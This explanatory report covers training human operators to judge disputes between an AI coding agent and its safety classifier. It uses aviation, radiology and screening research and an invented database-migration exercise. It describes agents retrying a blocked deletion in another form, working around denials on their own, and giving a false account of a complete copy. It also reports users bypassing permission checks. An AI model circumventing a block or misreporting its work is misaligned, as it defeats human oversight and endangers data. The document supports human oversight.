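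A stand-in working for the experimenters sat in the other pilot's seat and acted only when asked, so the pilots lacked the help a real crew would give. That probably lowered performance in general, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar events.

Another simulator experiment measured the drop. Instructors taught pilots to recover from two kinds of stall, and 73 per cent used the correct procedure for both at the first attempt. All of them eventually reached proficiency. Later, a strong tailwind caused an unannounced stall while the pilots were preparing for a different task, and only 22 per cent used the correct procedure.

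More flying experience may not make up for a lack of rehearsal. When experienced pilots rated US Air Force accident reports, total flying hours were associated with better decisions only if the crew had rehearsed the whole emergency. If the malfunction was familiar but the crew had never practised the wider situation, hours made no clear difference.

Clewley and Nixon (2019), in *Understanding Pilot Response to Flight Safety Events Using Categorisation Theory*, argue that people recognise an event by comparing it with a typical case or with particular cases they remember. If a drill always looks the same, trainees have only one case for comparison and may not recognise a real event that only loosely resembles it. Before the loss of Air France 447, at least thirteen other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings to ice. Four of those crews did not recognise the event, two took it for a different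 fault, and none connected it with the right procedure. Clewley and Nixon's argument is theoretical, and they did not test whether more varied training would have helped.

### Varied practice against predictable practice

An experiment published in 2018 tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulator modelled a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them, and they practised coping with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. The pilots were split into two groups of ten. Both groups made 14 practice runs, with the same number of each failure, and spent about half an hour at the controls.

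One group of pilots knew before each run what would fail and how to respond. They finished all their runs with one failure before starting the next failure, and most runs were exact repeats. The other group knew only that something would go wrong and had to work out what it was. The instructors explained the failure to this group after the first run of each pair. They also mixed the order of this group's failures and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the engine failure.

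Everyone then took the same test. Soon after the start of the take-off run, the right engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls could not counter the pull of a single engine at high power, so a pilot who slowed to land in the normal way risked losing control. The pilots had practised handling uneven thrust but never landing with it.

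| Result in the test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage spent using uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |

The groups were small, but if the type of practice made no difference, the chance of a gap this large in landings would be about 0.5 per cent (Fisher's exact test). Three pilots in the varied group had lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice, which gave them a preview of the test's main danger. The difference in landings remained significant when the researchers excluded these pilots.

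Varied practice did not make pilots significantly quicker at naming the failed engine or rudder. It seems to have helped them understand what the failure would do next, and they rated the events as easier to understand. The pilots also faced an unrelated fault, a speed indicator that gradually drifted from the true speed. The varied group named it in 118 seconds on average and the other group in 136, a difference that could easily be chance. So the benefit appeared when pilots could apply a practised principle to a new situation, and there is no clear sign that it extended to a different kind of fault. This is consistent with the narrow learning in the Berlin experiments.

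During practice, pilots in the varied training, who had no warning, took longer to identify most of the failures. An instructor who judged the two courses by those results would probably have picked the wrong one.

The experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts, because the test took place in the same session as the training. It also changed several things at once, so the benefit could have come from withholding warnings, varying the details, mixing the order, or some combination. A developer reviewing a blocked command doesn't have to control an aircraft at the same time, and the size of the effect may be quite different. But both pilots and developers have to recognise a familiar danger in unfamiliar surroundings, and varying an exercise on a computer takes little effort. These are good enough reasons to prefer varied exercises for AI operators until someone tests them with that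 group.

### Working backwards from the decision

In the event-based approach to training, which researchers set out for aviation in 1998, the trainer starts with the behaviour they want to see. They then write events into the exercise that call for that behaviour, so they know when to watch for it. Each training objective has its own events, and each event has its own measure of performance. Without planned events, trainees could watch a coding agent in a test environment for an afternoon and see nothing go wrong, or see only problems that teach them nothing about resolving a dispute.

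Designers should first choose the decisions that operators will rehearse. Each should be a specific choice, such as whether a blocked deletion should go ahead before the deadline, rather than a general aim such as understanding how the classifier works. Airlines that use evidence-based training draw their scenarios from data on accidents, incidents and routine flights, and they assess broad competencies instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. An AI team could similarly start with its own blocked actions, near misses and incidents. Since these leave out harm that nobody noticed, the team should also include the failures that would do the most damage.

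The competencies matter because a list of known failures is never complete. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if-then" checklists are becoming less adequate as automation multiplies the states an aircraft can be in. A coding agent with access to a shell can reach far more states than an airliner. Its operators will need to check the consequences of commands they have never seen, as well as recognise those covered in the course.

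Next, the trainer writes at least one scenario for each state the operator may face, including shared errors and outages. Some exercises should contain no fault, because if the agent is about to destroy something in every rehearsal, trainees will learn to always refuse.

Most scenarios should include evidence that settles the disagreement and comes from a source other than the AI system or its checker. For example, trainees could check a count directly in a database instead of relying on the agent's report of it. They should have enough time to find the evidence but should have to look for it, because an exercise that displays it automatically tests only reading. In a few scenarios, the evidence should not be available in time, so that trainees practise holding or escalating when they don't know which system is right.

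The trainer then writes down which actions count as correct, before anybody attempts the exercise. These should be visible acts, such as opening the backup log before approving a deletion, because an observer can't see whether somebody "showed good judgement". More than one route may be acceptable. The trainer can check the scenario by having two experienced engineers work through it separately. If they reach different answers, either the scenario or the organisation's own rule may be unclear. An unclear rule should be dealt with before any training takes place, as the contradictory manual at Überlingen showed.

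Varying the cues means changing details that should not affect the answer in some versions, and changing the detail that should in others. The coding tests by Wu and colleagues, which paired each dangerous task with a safe twin, are a good model. A trainee who sees both versions can't succeed by learning that a certain command is bad. The order should also vary, so that trainees can't infer that a block is real because the last one was a false alarm.

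The instructor has to decide how far to let a danger develop during the exercise. In stall training, some instructors ask pilots to delay their recovery so they can feel the stall build up. Other experts object that this teaches pilots to suppress their response to an alarm. The same problem would arise if an instructor told a developer to leave a harmful command running to see its effects. It is safer to let the trainee respond at once, then replay the case without the intervention during the review.

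A finished exercise may not follow its plan. According to Oser, Gualtieri and Dwyer, in *Guidelines for Assessing Exercise Design*, organisations rarely check whether it does, and without a check they can't tell whether the exercise helps anyone learn. A trial run with a colleague will often show that the decisive log is unreadable or that the trainee can bypass the decision.

### What to practise

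Surprised pilots often fall back on the maxim "aviate, navigate, communicate", which means keep the aircraft flying, then work out where it is going, then talk to others. Similarly, an AI operator's first step is to make the situation safe, often by pausing the agent so that it can't retry the blocked action in another form. Pausing can also do harm, so an operator should know before the exercise which jobs can stop at any moment, which can stop only between steps, and which do damage if they stop.

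After that, the operator should look for evidence independent of both systems. The agent's own explanation is quick to get but comes from the system whose judgement is in doubt, and asking the checker to look again is little better if it reads the same record. The operator should practise inspecting what the command would change, such as the files, database or account, and asking the person whose permission is at issue.

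Some evidence suggests that training can improve how people collect information after a surprise. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation regulator, reports on a simple technique for pilots to use when startled or surprised. Forty volunteer KLM pilots learned it in a classroom and a simulator, and afterwards they were better at collecting information following an unexpected event. Using both worked better than the classroom alone, but it also gave pilots more practice. NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last. The simulator sessions used coaching, which suggests that an AI team should budget for an instructor's time as well as for software.

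A decision also needs a time limit, and trainees should practise setting it themselves. They can work backwards from when harm would occur. If a disk will be full in 24 minutes and clearing it takes four, the operator has 20 minutes to decide. If the database's owner might need ten minutes to answer the phone, the operator should call within the first ten. An operator who hasn't decided by the limit takes the organisation's default course, and an exercise is a good time to check that the organisation has chosen one.

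The last skill to rehearse is handing over, which solo exercises easily leave out. The person taking over needs to know what the agent proposed, what has already run, which facts the operator has checked and where they came from, what remains unknown, and the deadline. At OpenAI, what responders had learned about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. A rehearsal can include a handover to a colleague who hasn't seen the first half, then test what that colleague believes about the situation.

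### An invented example: the blocked migration

The following case, including its times and figures, is invented. An AI agent is carrying out a migration in a retailer's database, which means moving the orders into a new table and then deleting the old one. The trainee is the on-call engineer and has had no part in the migration.

The exercise has four versions. In each one, the trainee can see the agent's messages, the checker's notices and a gauge of disk space. With a few clicks, they can also open the backup log and the approved change request, compare records in the two tables, and phone the database's owner, played by the instructor.

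| Minute | Checker right | Checker wrong, delay costly | Both wrong, outside warning | Checker unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The checker blocks the deletion of the old table | The checker blocks the deletion of the old table | The checker blocks the migration because the plan includes no backup | The software refuses the deletion because the checker has timed out |
| 2 | The agent reports a complete copy and asks for approval | The agent reports a complete copy and asks for approval | The agent adds a backup, the checker passes the plan, and the migration starts | The agent reports a complete copy and asks for approval |
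| 8 | The agent proposes the deletion again in a different form | The disk, 94 per cent full at the start, reaches 96 per cent | The warehouse phones to say that parcels carry the wrong addresses | The checker is still out of service |
| 15 | A manager asks when the migration will finish | A manager asks when the migration will finish | The warehouse is about to print more labels | The trainee's shift is nearly over |
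| End | 20: the exercise stops | 24: the disk is full and the shop can't take orders | 25: the delivery van leaves | 20: another engineer takes over |

#### Checker right

In this rehearsal, deleting the old table would remove 250,000 orders from the live system, because the copy skipped orders from customers without an email address. The database's counts show 2,400,000 orders in the old table and 2,150,000 in the new one. The agent's explanation, that the checker objected only because it did not recognise the new table, sounds reasonable, and disk space is steady at 60 per cent.

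The trainee should pause the agent before it tries another route, compare the tables, leave the block in place and tell the owner which records are missing. They should not try to repair the copy without knowing why it failed. A common mistake would be to ask the agent whether the copy is complete and approve the deletion if it answers yes.

#### Checker wrong and delay costly

The notice and the agent's explanation are worded exactly as before, but this time the explanation is true. Both tables hold 2,400,000 orders, and a sample of records matches in every field. The approved request names the old table and says to delete it after the copy. According to the backup log, the team restored the data from a backup that morning. The disk gauge is rising by one percentage point every four minutes.

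The trainee should pause any job that is filling the disk unnecessarily, verify the copy and the permission, then approve this one deletion by minute 20, leaving four minutes for it to finish. They should then confirm that the deletion freed space and report the false alarm to whoever maintains the checker. Someone who has just completed the previous version might uphold the block because deletion is irreversible, and let the shop go offline. The opposite mistake is to switch the checker off for the rest of the session, which also removes protection against unexamined commands.

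In this version, trainees must weigh the harm a halt causes against the harm it might prevent. A halt does little harm in the first few minutes. It does more as the disk fills, so a higher chance of harm from resuming is needed to justify continuing the halt.

#### Both wrong, with an outside warning

The initial dispute ends with both systems accepting a faulty migration. The agent corrected its plan after the checker objected, but both relied on an outdated description of the tables, so the migration is copying each customer's billing address into the delivery address field. All the counts still match. The migration runs in batches, and the warehouse reads each order from the new table as it arrives.

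Only the phone call from the warehouse points to the error. The trainee should pause the migration at the end of the current batch, ask the warehouse to hold its parcels and labels, and compare a few of the affected orders in the two tables. They should then call the owner, who can switch the warehouse back to the old table. A trainee who relies on the agreement between the AI system and its checker will tell the warehouse that the migration has passed its checks and suggest looking at the label printer. Counting records settled the case in which the checker was right, but here it would falsely reassure the trainee, because the right number of orders can still contain the wrong information.

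#### Checker unavailable

In the rehearsal, the screen shows a refusal, and the agent describes the deletion as blocked. According to the small print, the checker returned no verdict, and its status page lists an outage that began three minutes before the request. The disk is 60 per cent full, so the operator doesn't have to decide that day.

The trainee should recognise that no system has approved the deletion or objected to it. Because the disk has plenty of space, the sensible course is to leave the old table alone until the checker returns or a second engineer has reviewed the command. The trainee then hands the job over and writes a note explaining what is waiting, why, and what nobody has checked. Some trainees will spend the whole exercise looking for a danger that the refusal seems to imply, while others will notice that there was no objection and run the deletion by hand.

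A team would replace these details with its own and write further variants of each version. In one variant, the checker might be right about a missing backup even though the counts match, and in another, the owner might not answer the phone. Trainees who have practiced the migration four times should next make the same decisions in a different job, such as changing access permissions or clearing out stored files, so the team can tell whether they learned more than how to handle the migration.

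### Replayed records or invented cases

Teams can also build an exercise by replaying a real log. Real logs contain clutter that invented cases tend to lack, such as unrelated warnings, badly named files and a colleague's half-finished work. Trainees can't dismiss the exercise as unrealistic, and an organisation that keeps full records already has the material.

Logs of past incidents show only the consequences of the original operator's choices, so if a trainee pauses the agent where that operator let it run, the rehearsal can't continue from the log. Logs may also expose customers' data, and a trainee who remembers the incident will know the answer. A collection of past incidents also over-represents failures that somebody noticed.

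An invented case in a working copy of the system can respond to whatever the trainee does, but people who write such cases tend to leave out irrelevant facts, so everything on the screen matters. A reasonable compromise is to start from a real record, remove the private data, and continue from the point of decision in an isolated copy of the system. The instructor can then add any evidence that a different ending requires.

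The team must also choose between a live agent and scripted messages. A live agent may behave differently on each run, which gives variety but can spoil the exercise if the agent unexpectedly corrects its own mistake. Scripted messages give every trainee the same problem, so they are better for comparing trainees. For open practice, a live agent will probably expose more of what operators find difficult.

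Exercises do not need to reproduce every screen. Military and emergency services practise hard decisions through tactical decision games, which are designed mostly to recreate the mental demands of an incident, with less attention to technical detail. Two colleagues could rehearse the migration with printed logs and a clock. That would train the reasoning and the handover at little cost, but the trainee would need the actual tools to discover that the backup log takes four minutes to find in the real software.

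### Clues that give the answer away

Inside Science reports that pilots in simulator training can often guess what is about to happen because the sessions follow a pattern. Software exercises offer many similar clues. The customer may be called Test User, the database may hold exactly a thousand records, or the only recently edited file may be the one with the evidence. If the instructor's phone calls always bring bad news, operators will expect trouble whenever the phone rings.

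Designers can find such clues by showing colleagues only the opening minutes and asking which version they are in. Apart from the disk gauge, the checker-right and checker-wrong versions of the migration should look the same until somebody opens another source. If colleagues guess correctly much more than half the time, something is giving the answer away, and asking them why they guessed as they did will usually reveal it. The disk gauge is a weakness in the example, because trainees could learn that a full disk means the checker is wrong. Adding a variant with a full disk and a faulty copy would fix that.

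Simply being in a training session leads people to expect that something will go wrong. Even the Dutch pilots in the varied group knew that each practice run contained a malfunction. Uneventful exercises reduce this expectation but can't remove it. Planting events in live work can remove it, but has its own risks.

### When the model changes

AI products change much faster than aircraft, so a simulated rehearsal can become outdated sooner than a flight simulator, which can stay accurate for years. An exercise written for the first design of Claude Code's auto mode would teach operators to expect an unattended run to end after repeated blocks, but the agent now keeps working.

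Even in older fields, training scenarios often stay unchanged until their owners replace them at considerable expense. Researchers have looked at using data on recent trends and emergencies to suggest updates, with each scenario tagged by the skills it trains. This work is still exploratory, but the tagging is easy to copy. An AI team can record which model, checker, rules and screen wording each scenario assumes, then look up which scenarios a new release affects.

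After an update, the team should run the scenario again with the new systems. The agent may no longer propose the faulty migration, or the checker may now block it for a different reason. In either case, the team has to decide whether the failure could still occur. If the update has ruled it out, the team can drop it from the rehearsal. If it has only become rarer, it may deserve more practice, since operators will see it less often in their work. A scripted version can then preserve the behaviour, as long as the notices on the screen match the current product.

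Language models could help write variants, since changing the names, times and surrounding tasks by hand is tedious. A person still has to check that the planted evidence settles the case and that the listed actions are right. If the generator comes from the same family as the agent or checker, all three may share a blind spot, and the generator would then be unlikely to invent a scenario that exposes it. The team should therefore keep taking cases from real incidents, outside testers and its own engineers' worries.

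### The review afterwards

Without a debrief, trainees draw their own conclusions from an exercise. Someone who approved a dangerous command without bad consequences may decide they judged well. In a debrief, the trainee and the instructor review what happened and agree on what to do differently.

The research on debriefs is unusually favourable. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples and found that debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who is debriefed does better than about 75 per cent of people who are not. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success.

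*Debriefs*, a review of team learning, describes the 2013 result as a 25 per cent gain in effectiveness. The 25 is probably a difference in percentiles, since a rise of 0.67 standard deviations moves somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. It doesn't mean that a debriefed operator makes 25 per cent fewer mistakes.

The averages also combine very different studies. ACU (the Australian Catholic University), summarizing two meta-analyses on debriefing, notes that the smaller one covered 31 studies of varying quality, some without random assignment, and that the results differed widely. None of these figures is specific to disputes between an AI system and its checker. They support holding a review, but they can't be used to predict how much it would improve an operator's decisions about blocked commands.

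The larger meta-analysis found that reviews worked better when they matched the training, with individual feedback for individuals and team feedback for teams. A lone developer who misread a log needs to go through that log. If someone read the log correctly but the person on the next shift misunderstood the handover, both should attend the review.

When reviewing a disagreement state, the instructor should ask what the trainee believed at each decision point before revealing which system was right. The instructor can then compare the answers with the record of what the trainee opened, to distinguish the three routes to error from the Berlin experiments. A trainee who never opened the table counts needs to learn where the evidence was. A trainee who opened them and remembers two equal numbers needs practice in comparing what they see with what they expect. A trainee who saw the missing orders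 and approved the deletion anyway needs to explain why. The reason may be a rule that nobody understands or a manager whom nobody dares to contradict.

The outcome of an exercise doesn't reliably show whether the trainee decided well. In the version where the checker is wrong, a trainee might save the shop by approving the deletion as soon as the agent asks, without investigating. The review should treat that as an error, because the same choice would destroy orders in the version where the checker is right. Running that version immediately afterwards shows the trainee why more effectively than a lecture would.

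After the review, the trainee should try another variant without knowing which one it is. The instructor should write down anything in the exercise that confused trainees but wasn't meant to. For example, if several trainees fail to find the backup log, the team should consider moving it somewhere easier to find before training anyone else to look for it.

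## How can operators stay ready for a state they rarely see?

A developer who handled every version of the migration exercise well may not face a serious dispute between an agent and its checker for months. By then, the developer may no longer expect a block to be right, may approve prompts out of habit after seeing so many harmless ones, or may have forgotten how to check. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

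### Rarity

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained observers miss rare targets too.

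Specialists at work also show the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, with the radiologists' consent. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. During normal work, radiologists missed about 30 per cent of the added cancers, more than double the rate in the session. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of this work, suggests rarity might explain half the cancers missed in screening. But rarity wasn't the only difference between normal work and the session, so some of the gap may have other causes.

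It matters how rare each kind of danger is, as well as how rare danger is overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A developer who sees blocked uploads every week may still be unprepared for a blocked database deletion.

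People still seem able to recognise a target when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but they told targets from other objects about as well as before. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

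Feedback after every case made the shift larger. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. A tool that tells a developer after each block that it was a false alarm could have the same effect, even though every message is true.

In most of these studies, people search a picture for a target, whereas the checker alerts the operator to a disagreement. The rare event for the operator is a *correct* objection. If only about 2 per cent of blocks are correct, as in the earlier calculation, they are as rare as the targets in many of these experiments. The search studies apply more directly to an operator who reads commands that the checker has passed, looking for one it should have blocked.

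*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes a rival explanation: people disengage from a task more often when targets are rare, and miss targets while their minds wander. If so, practice in recognising dangers would help less than work that holds the operator's attention.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an older experiment that supports the importance of attention. People in a flight simulation caught over 70 per cent of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves. They caught far fewer of the automation's failures when it monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. Developers who use coding agents nearly always have other work to do, which is much of the reason they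 use them.

### Repeated approval

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

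They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, and the remaining figures can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

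Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier (right-hand column), about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

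Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Rest breaks might prevent some of the testers' decline, but most of the problem would remain, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

The classifier's maker ran this test and used the result to justify a new default for its product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a production database would probably read more carefully. But the testers could also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

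Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the study can't show whether they had trouble telling dangerous commands from harmless ones or were inclined to approve prompts in general. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3 per cent of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, late in a session they were only about 1.7 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one.

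The decline also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Someone who has approved 50 harmless prompts has formed a habit, but has also learned that dangerous prompts are rare. To separate the two effects, a study would need to compare sessions of equal length with different numbers of dangerous commands.

Users do refuse other requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This may be because plans arrive less often and give users more to judge. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

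Some people deal with frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Auto mode removes most prompts and so most of the repetition. The remaining disputes are rarer, which may make the developer less ready for them. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had included a denial. The agent usually works around a denial by itself, so the prompts that follow repeated blocks are presumably even rarer.

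### Forgetting

Operators may also lose skills they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped practising. They had lost almost no skill right after training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would then perform about as well as someone at the 8th percentile did just after training.

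Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, and accuracy faded more than speed. Deciding whether an agent or its checker is right is a mental task in which accuracy matters most, so both findings suggest that this skill is more prone to fading. However, 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories, and skill at artificial tasks faded more than skill at natural ones. An engineer's knowledge of a familiar database may therefore last longer than a student's memory of an arbitrary task.

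*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger meta-analysis, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedural skills with a physical component, such as operating equipment. Without use, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Checking a blocked command takes hardly any physical skill, so these intervals are only a starting point. Arthur and colleagues' comparison of mental and physical tasks suggests that an operator's judgement may fade sooner. It may also fade unevenly, so that an engineer could remember for years that a table count needs checking but forget within weeks where the backup log is.

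### Short bursts of practice

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. That remedy used short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned after each case whether they had been right.

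*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people judged 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays without feedback. Only 2 per cent of the images contained a threat. The experimenters interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 other images, half of which contained a threat, and gave feedback on those. With these bursts, people missed threats in the main task no more often than they did when half the bags contained one.

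In that experiment, people became readier to report a threat but no better at telling threats from harmless objects. Two later studies, one of cervical-cancer screeners and one of baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved discrimination. Even without better discrimination, bursts are worthwhile where missing a danger is far worse than halting needlessly.

The practice added 400 images for every 1,000 real ones, and the effect of a burst faded within a few dozen cases. If the effect fades with the number of cases, it could last years for an operator who sees one dispute a month, but nobody seems to have tested whether it fades with cases or with hours. It is safer to assume hours, so a burst makes most sense immediately before a period of known risk, such as a week on call or a large migration. An engineer could spend 15 minutes judging ten blocked commands, half of them truly dangerous,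 and see the answer after each.

A forced wait before operators can approve a command may not be enough to keep them ready, though it seems a simpler remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar delays did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in search experiments. It also describes a more promising method, in which people point to the item that most resembles a target instead of deciding whether one is present. This eliminated the effect, but people then picked out a suspect in every image. When other researchers added a final yes-or-no decision, the effect came back. Similarly, developers prompted to name the worst thing a command could do might answer well and then approve it as usual.

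### Planted threats

Airport security routinely uses planted events. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10 per cent of the 250 real displays contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the real ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The other half received their extra displays in one block. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and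 false alarms stayed very rare.

The next experiment showed that the benefit is narrow. People looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. The larger a letter's share of the planted targets, the more real examples of it people found. When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding an O. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain these results.

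The result agrees with the narrow learning in the Berlin experiments, although letters on a screen are far simpler than commands, and learning a broad category such as "destructive command" might transfer better than learning a shape. A team that plants only examples of data exfiltration should not expect its operators to become more alert to the deletion of a shared branch.

A fourth experiment tested whether planted targets helped because people got feedback on them or because they made targets more frequent. They helped even without feedback, so the main cause was probably that targets seemed more common. Feedback still seems worth giving, because without it people missed about 30 per cent of the planted targets and never knew they had been there.

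Evidence from airports is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But these airports may have differed in other ways, and the authorities keep performance data secret, so outsiders can't check how large or lasting the benefit is.

In Chen and Howe's experiments, people knew about the planted cases in advance, since a hospital could not secretly plant scans among its radiologists' work. Targets appeared in 4 per cent of the real images, and the planted cases raised the overall share to 44 per cent. Compared with the usual practice of having two people read every image, planting probably raised both correct detections and false alarms, but Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that it made people better at telling images with targets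 from those without.

People also became slower. In the first experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image held no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Only 13 or 14 people did the first reading in each arrangement, but a team should still expect checks to take longer. An operator who spends longer on every harmless block may start looking for ways to avoid the checks.

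### Simulated phishing

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. This method resembles planting a dangerous command in a developer's work, and researchers have tested the emails on a much larger scale than in any study of AI operators.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues published a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a large American hospital system received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who received training after a mistake failed later simulations only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

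The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2 per cent of recipients fell for the least convincing message and about 31 per cent for the most convincing. If a team plants an easy case one month and a hard one the next, its operators' results could therefore vary widely even if their skill stays the same.

Most employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson did better later, but they had chosen to complete it and may already have been more careful. The trial is strong evidence against expecting much from a planted event followed by a web page, but weaker evidence about a rehearsal in which the operator investigates a case and then reviews it with an instructor.

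### Spaced refreshers

The result for the annual course also matters for refresher schedules, because repeating a course more often won't help if the course had little effect. A team should therefore establish that its exercises improve decisions before working out how often to repeat them.

The table uses the 2025 meta-analysis to estimate roughly how quickly the gains from an exercise fade, if the exercise works. It assumes that people lose those gains at a constant rate, with half gone after 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

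| Time since last practice | Accuracy gain lost | Speed gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23% | 12% |
| 6 months | 46% | 23% |
| 12 months | 92% | 46% |

Real forgetting probably doesn't follow a straight line, and tasks vary widely around the averages. But the calculation gives little support to annual training in a skill that operators never use in between. A refresher every three months would be a reasonable first guess for disputes that could cause serious damage. The team can then adjust the interval based on how operators do on the first case of each refresher, since results on later cases would also reflect what they had just relearned.

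Arthur and colleagues' review points to two ways of slowing the loss. The first is overlearning, or continuing to practise after the first correct performance. Earlier reviewers considered it the most important influence on how long a skill lasts. An operator who resolves one exercise correctly should therefore do several more before stopping. The second is to practise in conditions like those of the real task, because familiar cues help people recall what they learned, so at least some refreshers should use the actual screens.

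Real disputes can also serve as practice, as long as the operator later learns whether their decision was right. Without that feedback, an operator who approves a blocked command practises only the act of approving.

### When most disputes are drills

The rarer real disputes are, the more planting skews what operators see towards artificial ones. If an on-call engineer meets one real dispute a month and the team plants four more, 80 per cent of the disputes are artificial. The table shows what happens at other rates if real and planted disputes arrive in random order.

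| Planted per month, with one real | Share that are artificial | Chance that the next four are all drills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 66% |

An engineer who assumes that every dispute is a drill will be right four times out of five, but may hesitate to wake the database's owner at 3 a.m. or spend the first minutes looking for signs of a drill instead of pausing the agent. Approving a planted command does no damage, so with each wrong approval the engineer learns that mistakes have no consequences.

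Planting also changes how often objections seem to be right. Suppose only 2 per cent of real objections are correct, but half of the planted ones are. About two of the month's five disputes, or 40 per cent, will then involve a correct objection. This will make the engineer more willing to halt, which is the purpose of planting when a missed danger could destroy a database. But when delay is harmful, such as when a disk is about to fill up and needs to be freed, the same willingness to halt could cause an outage.

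The best protection is to make the right first steps the same for drills and real disputes. If the engineer always pauses what can safely stop, looks for independent evidence and sets a deadline, the engineer gains nothing by guessing whether a dispute is a drill. The team should reveal a drill only after the engineer has decided, and nobody should suffer for having escalated one, because even a colleague's complaint that "it was only a test" can undo much of the training.

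As in simulator exercises, the team should remove clues that give away a planted case, such as a regular arrival time. Afterwards, it should tell engineers which disputes were real and review the real ones at least as thoroughly as the drills. Otherwise, engineers may remember a real near miss as another exercise.

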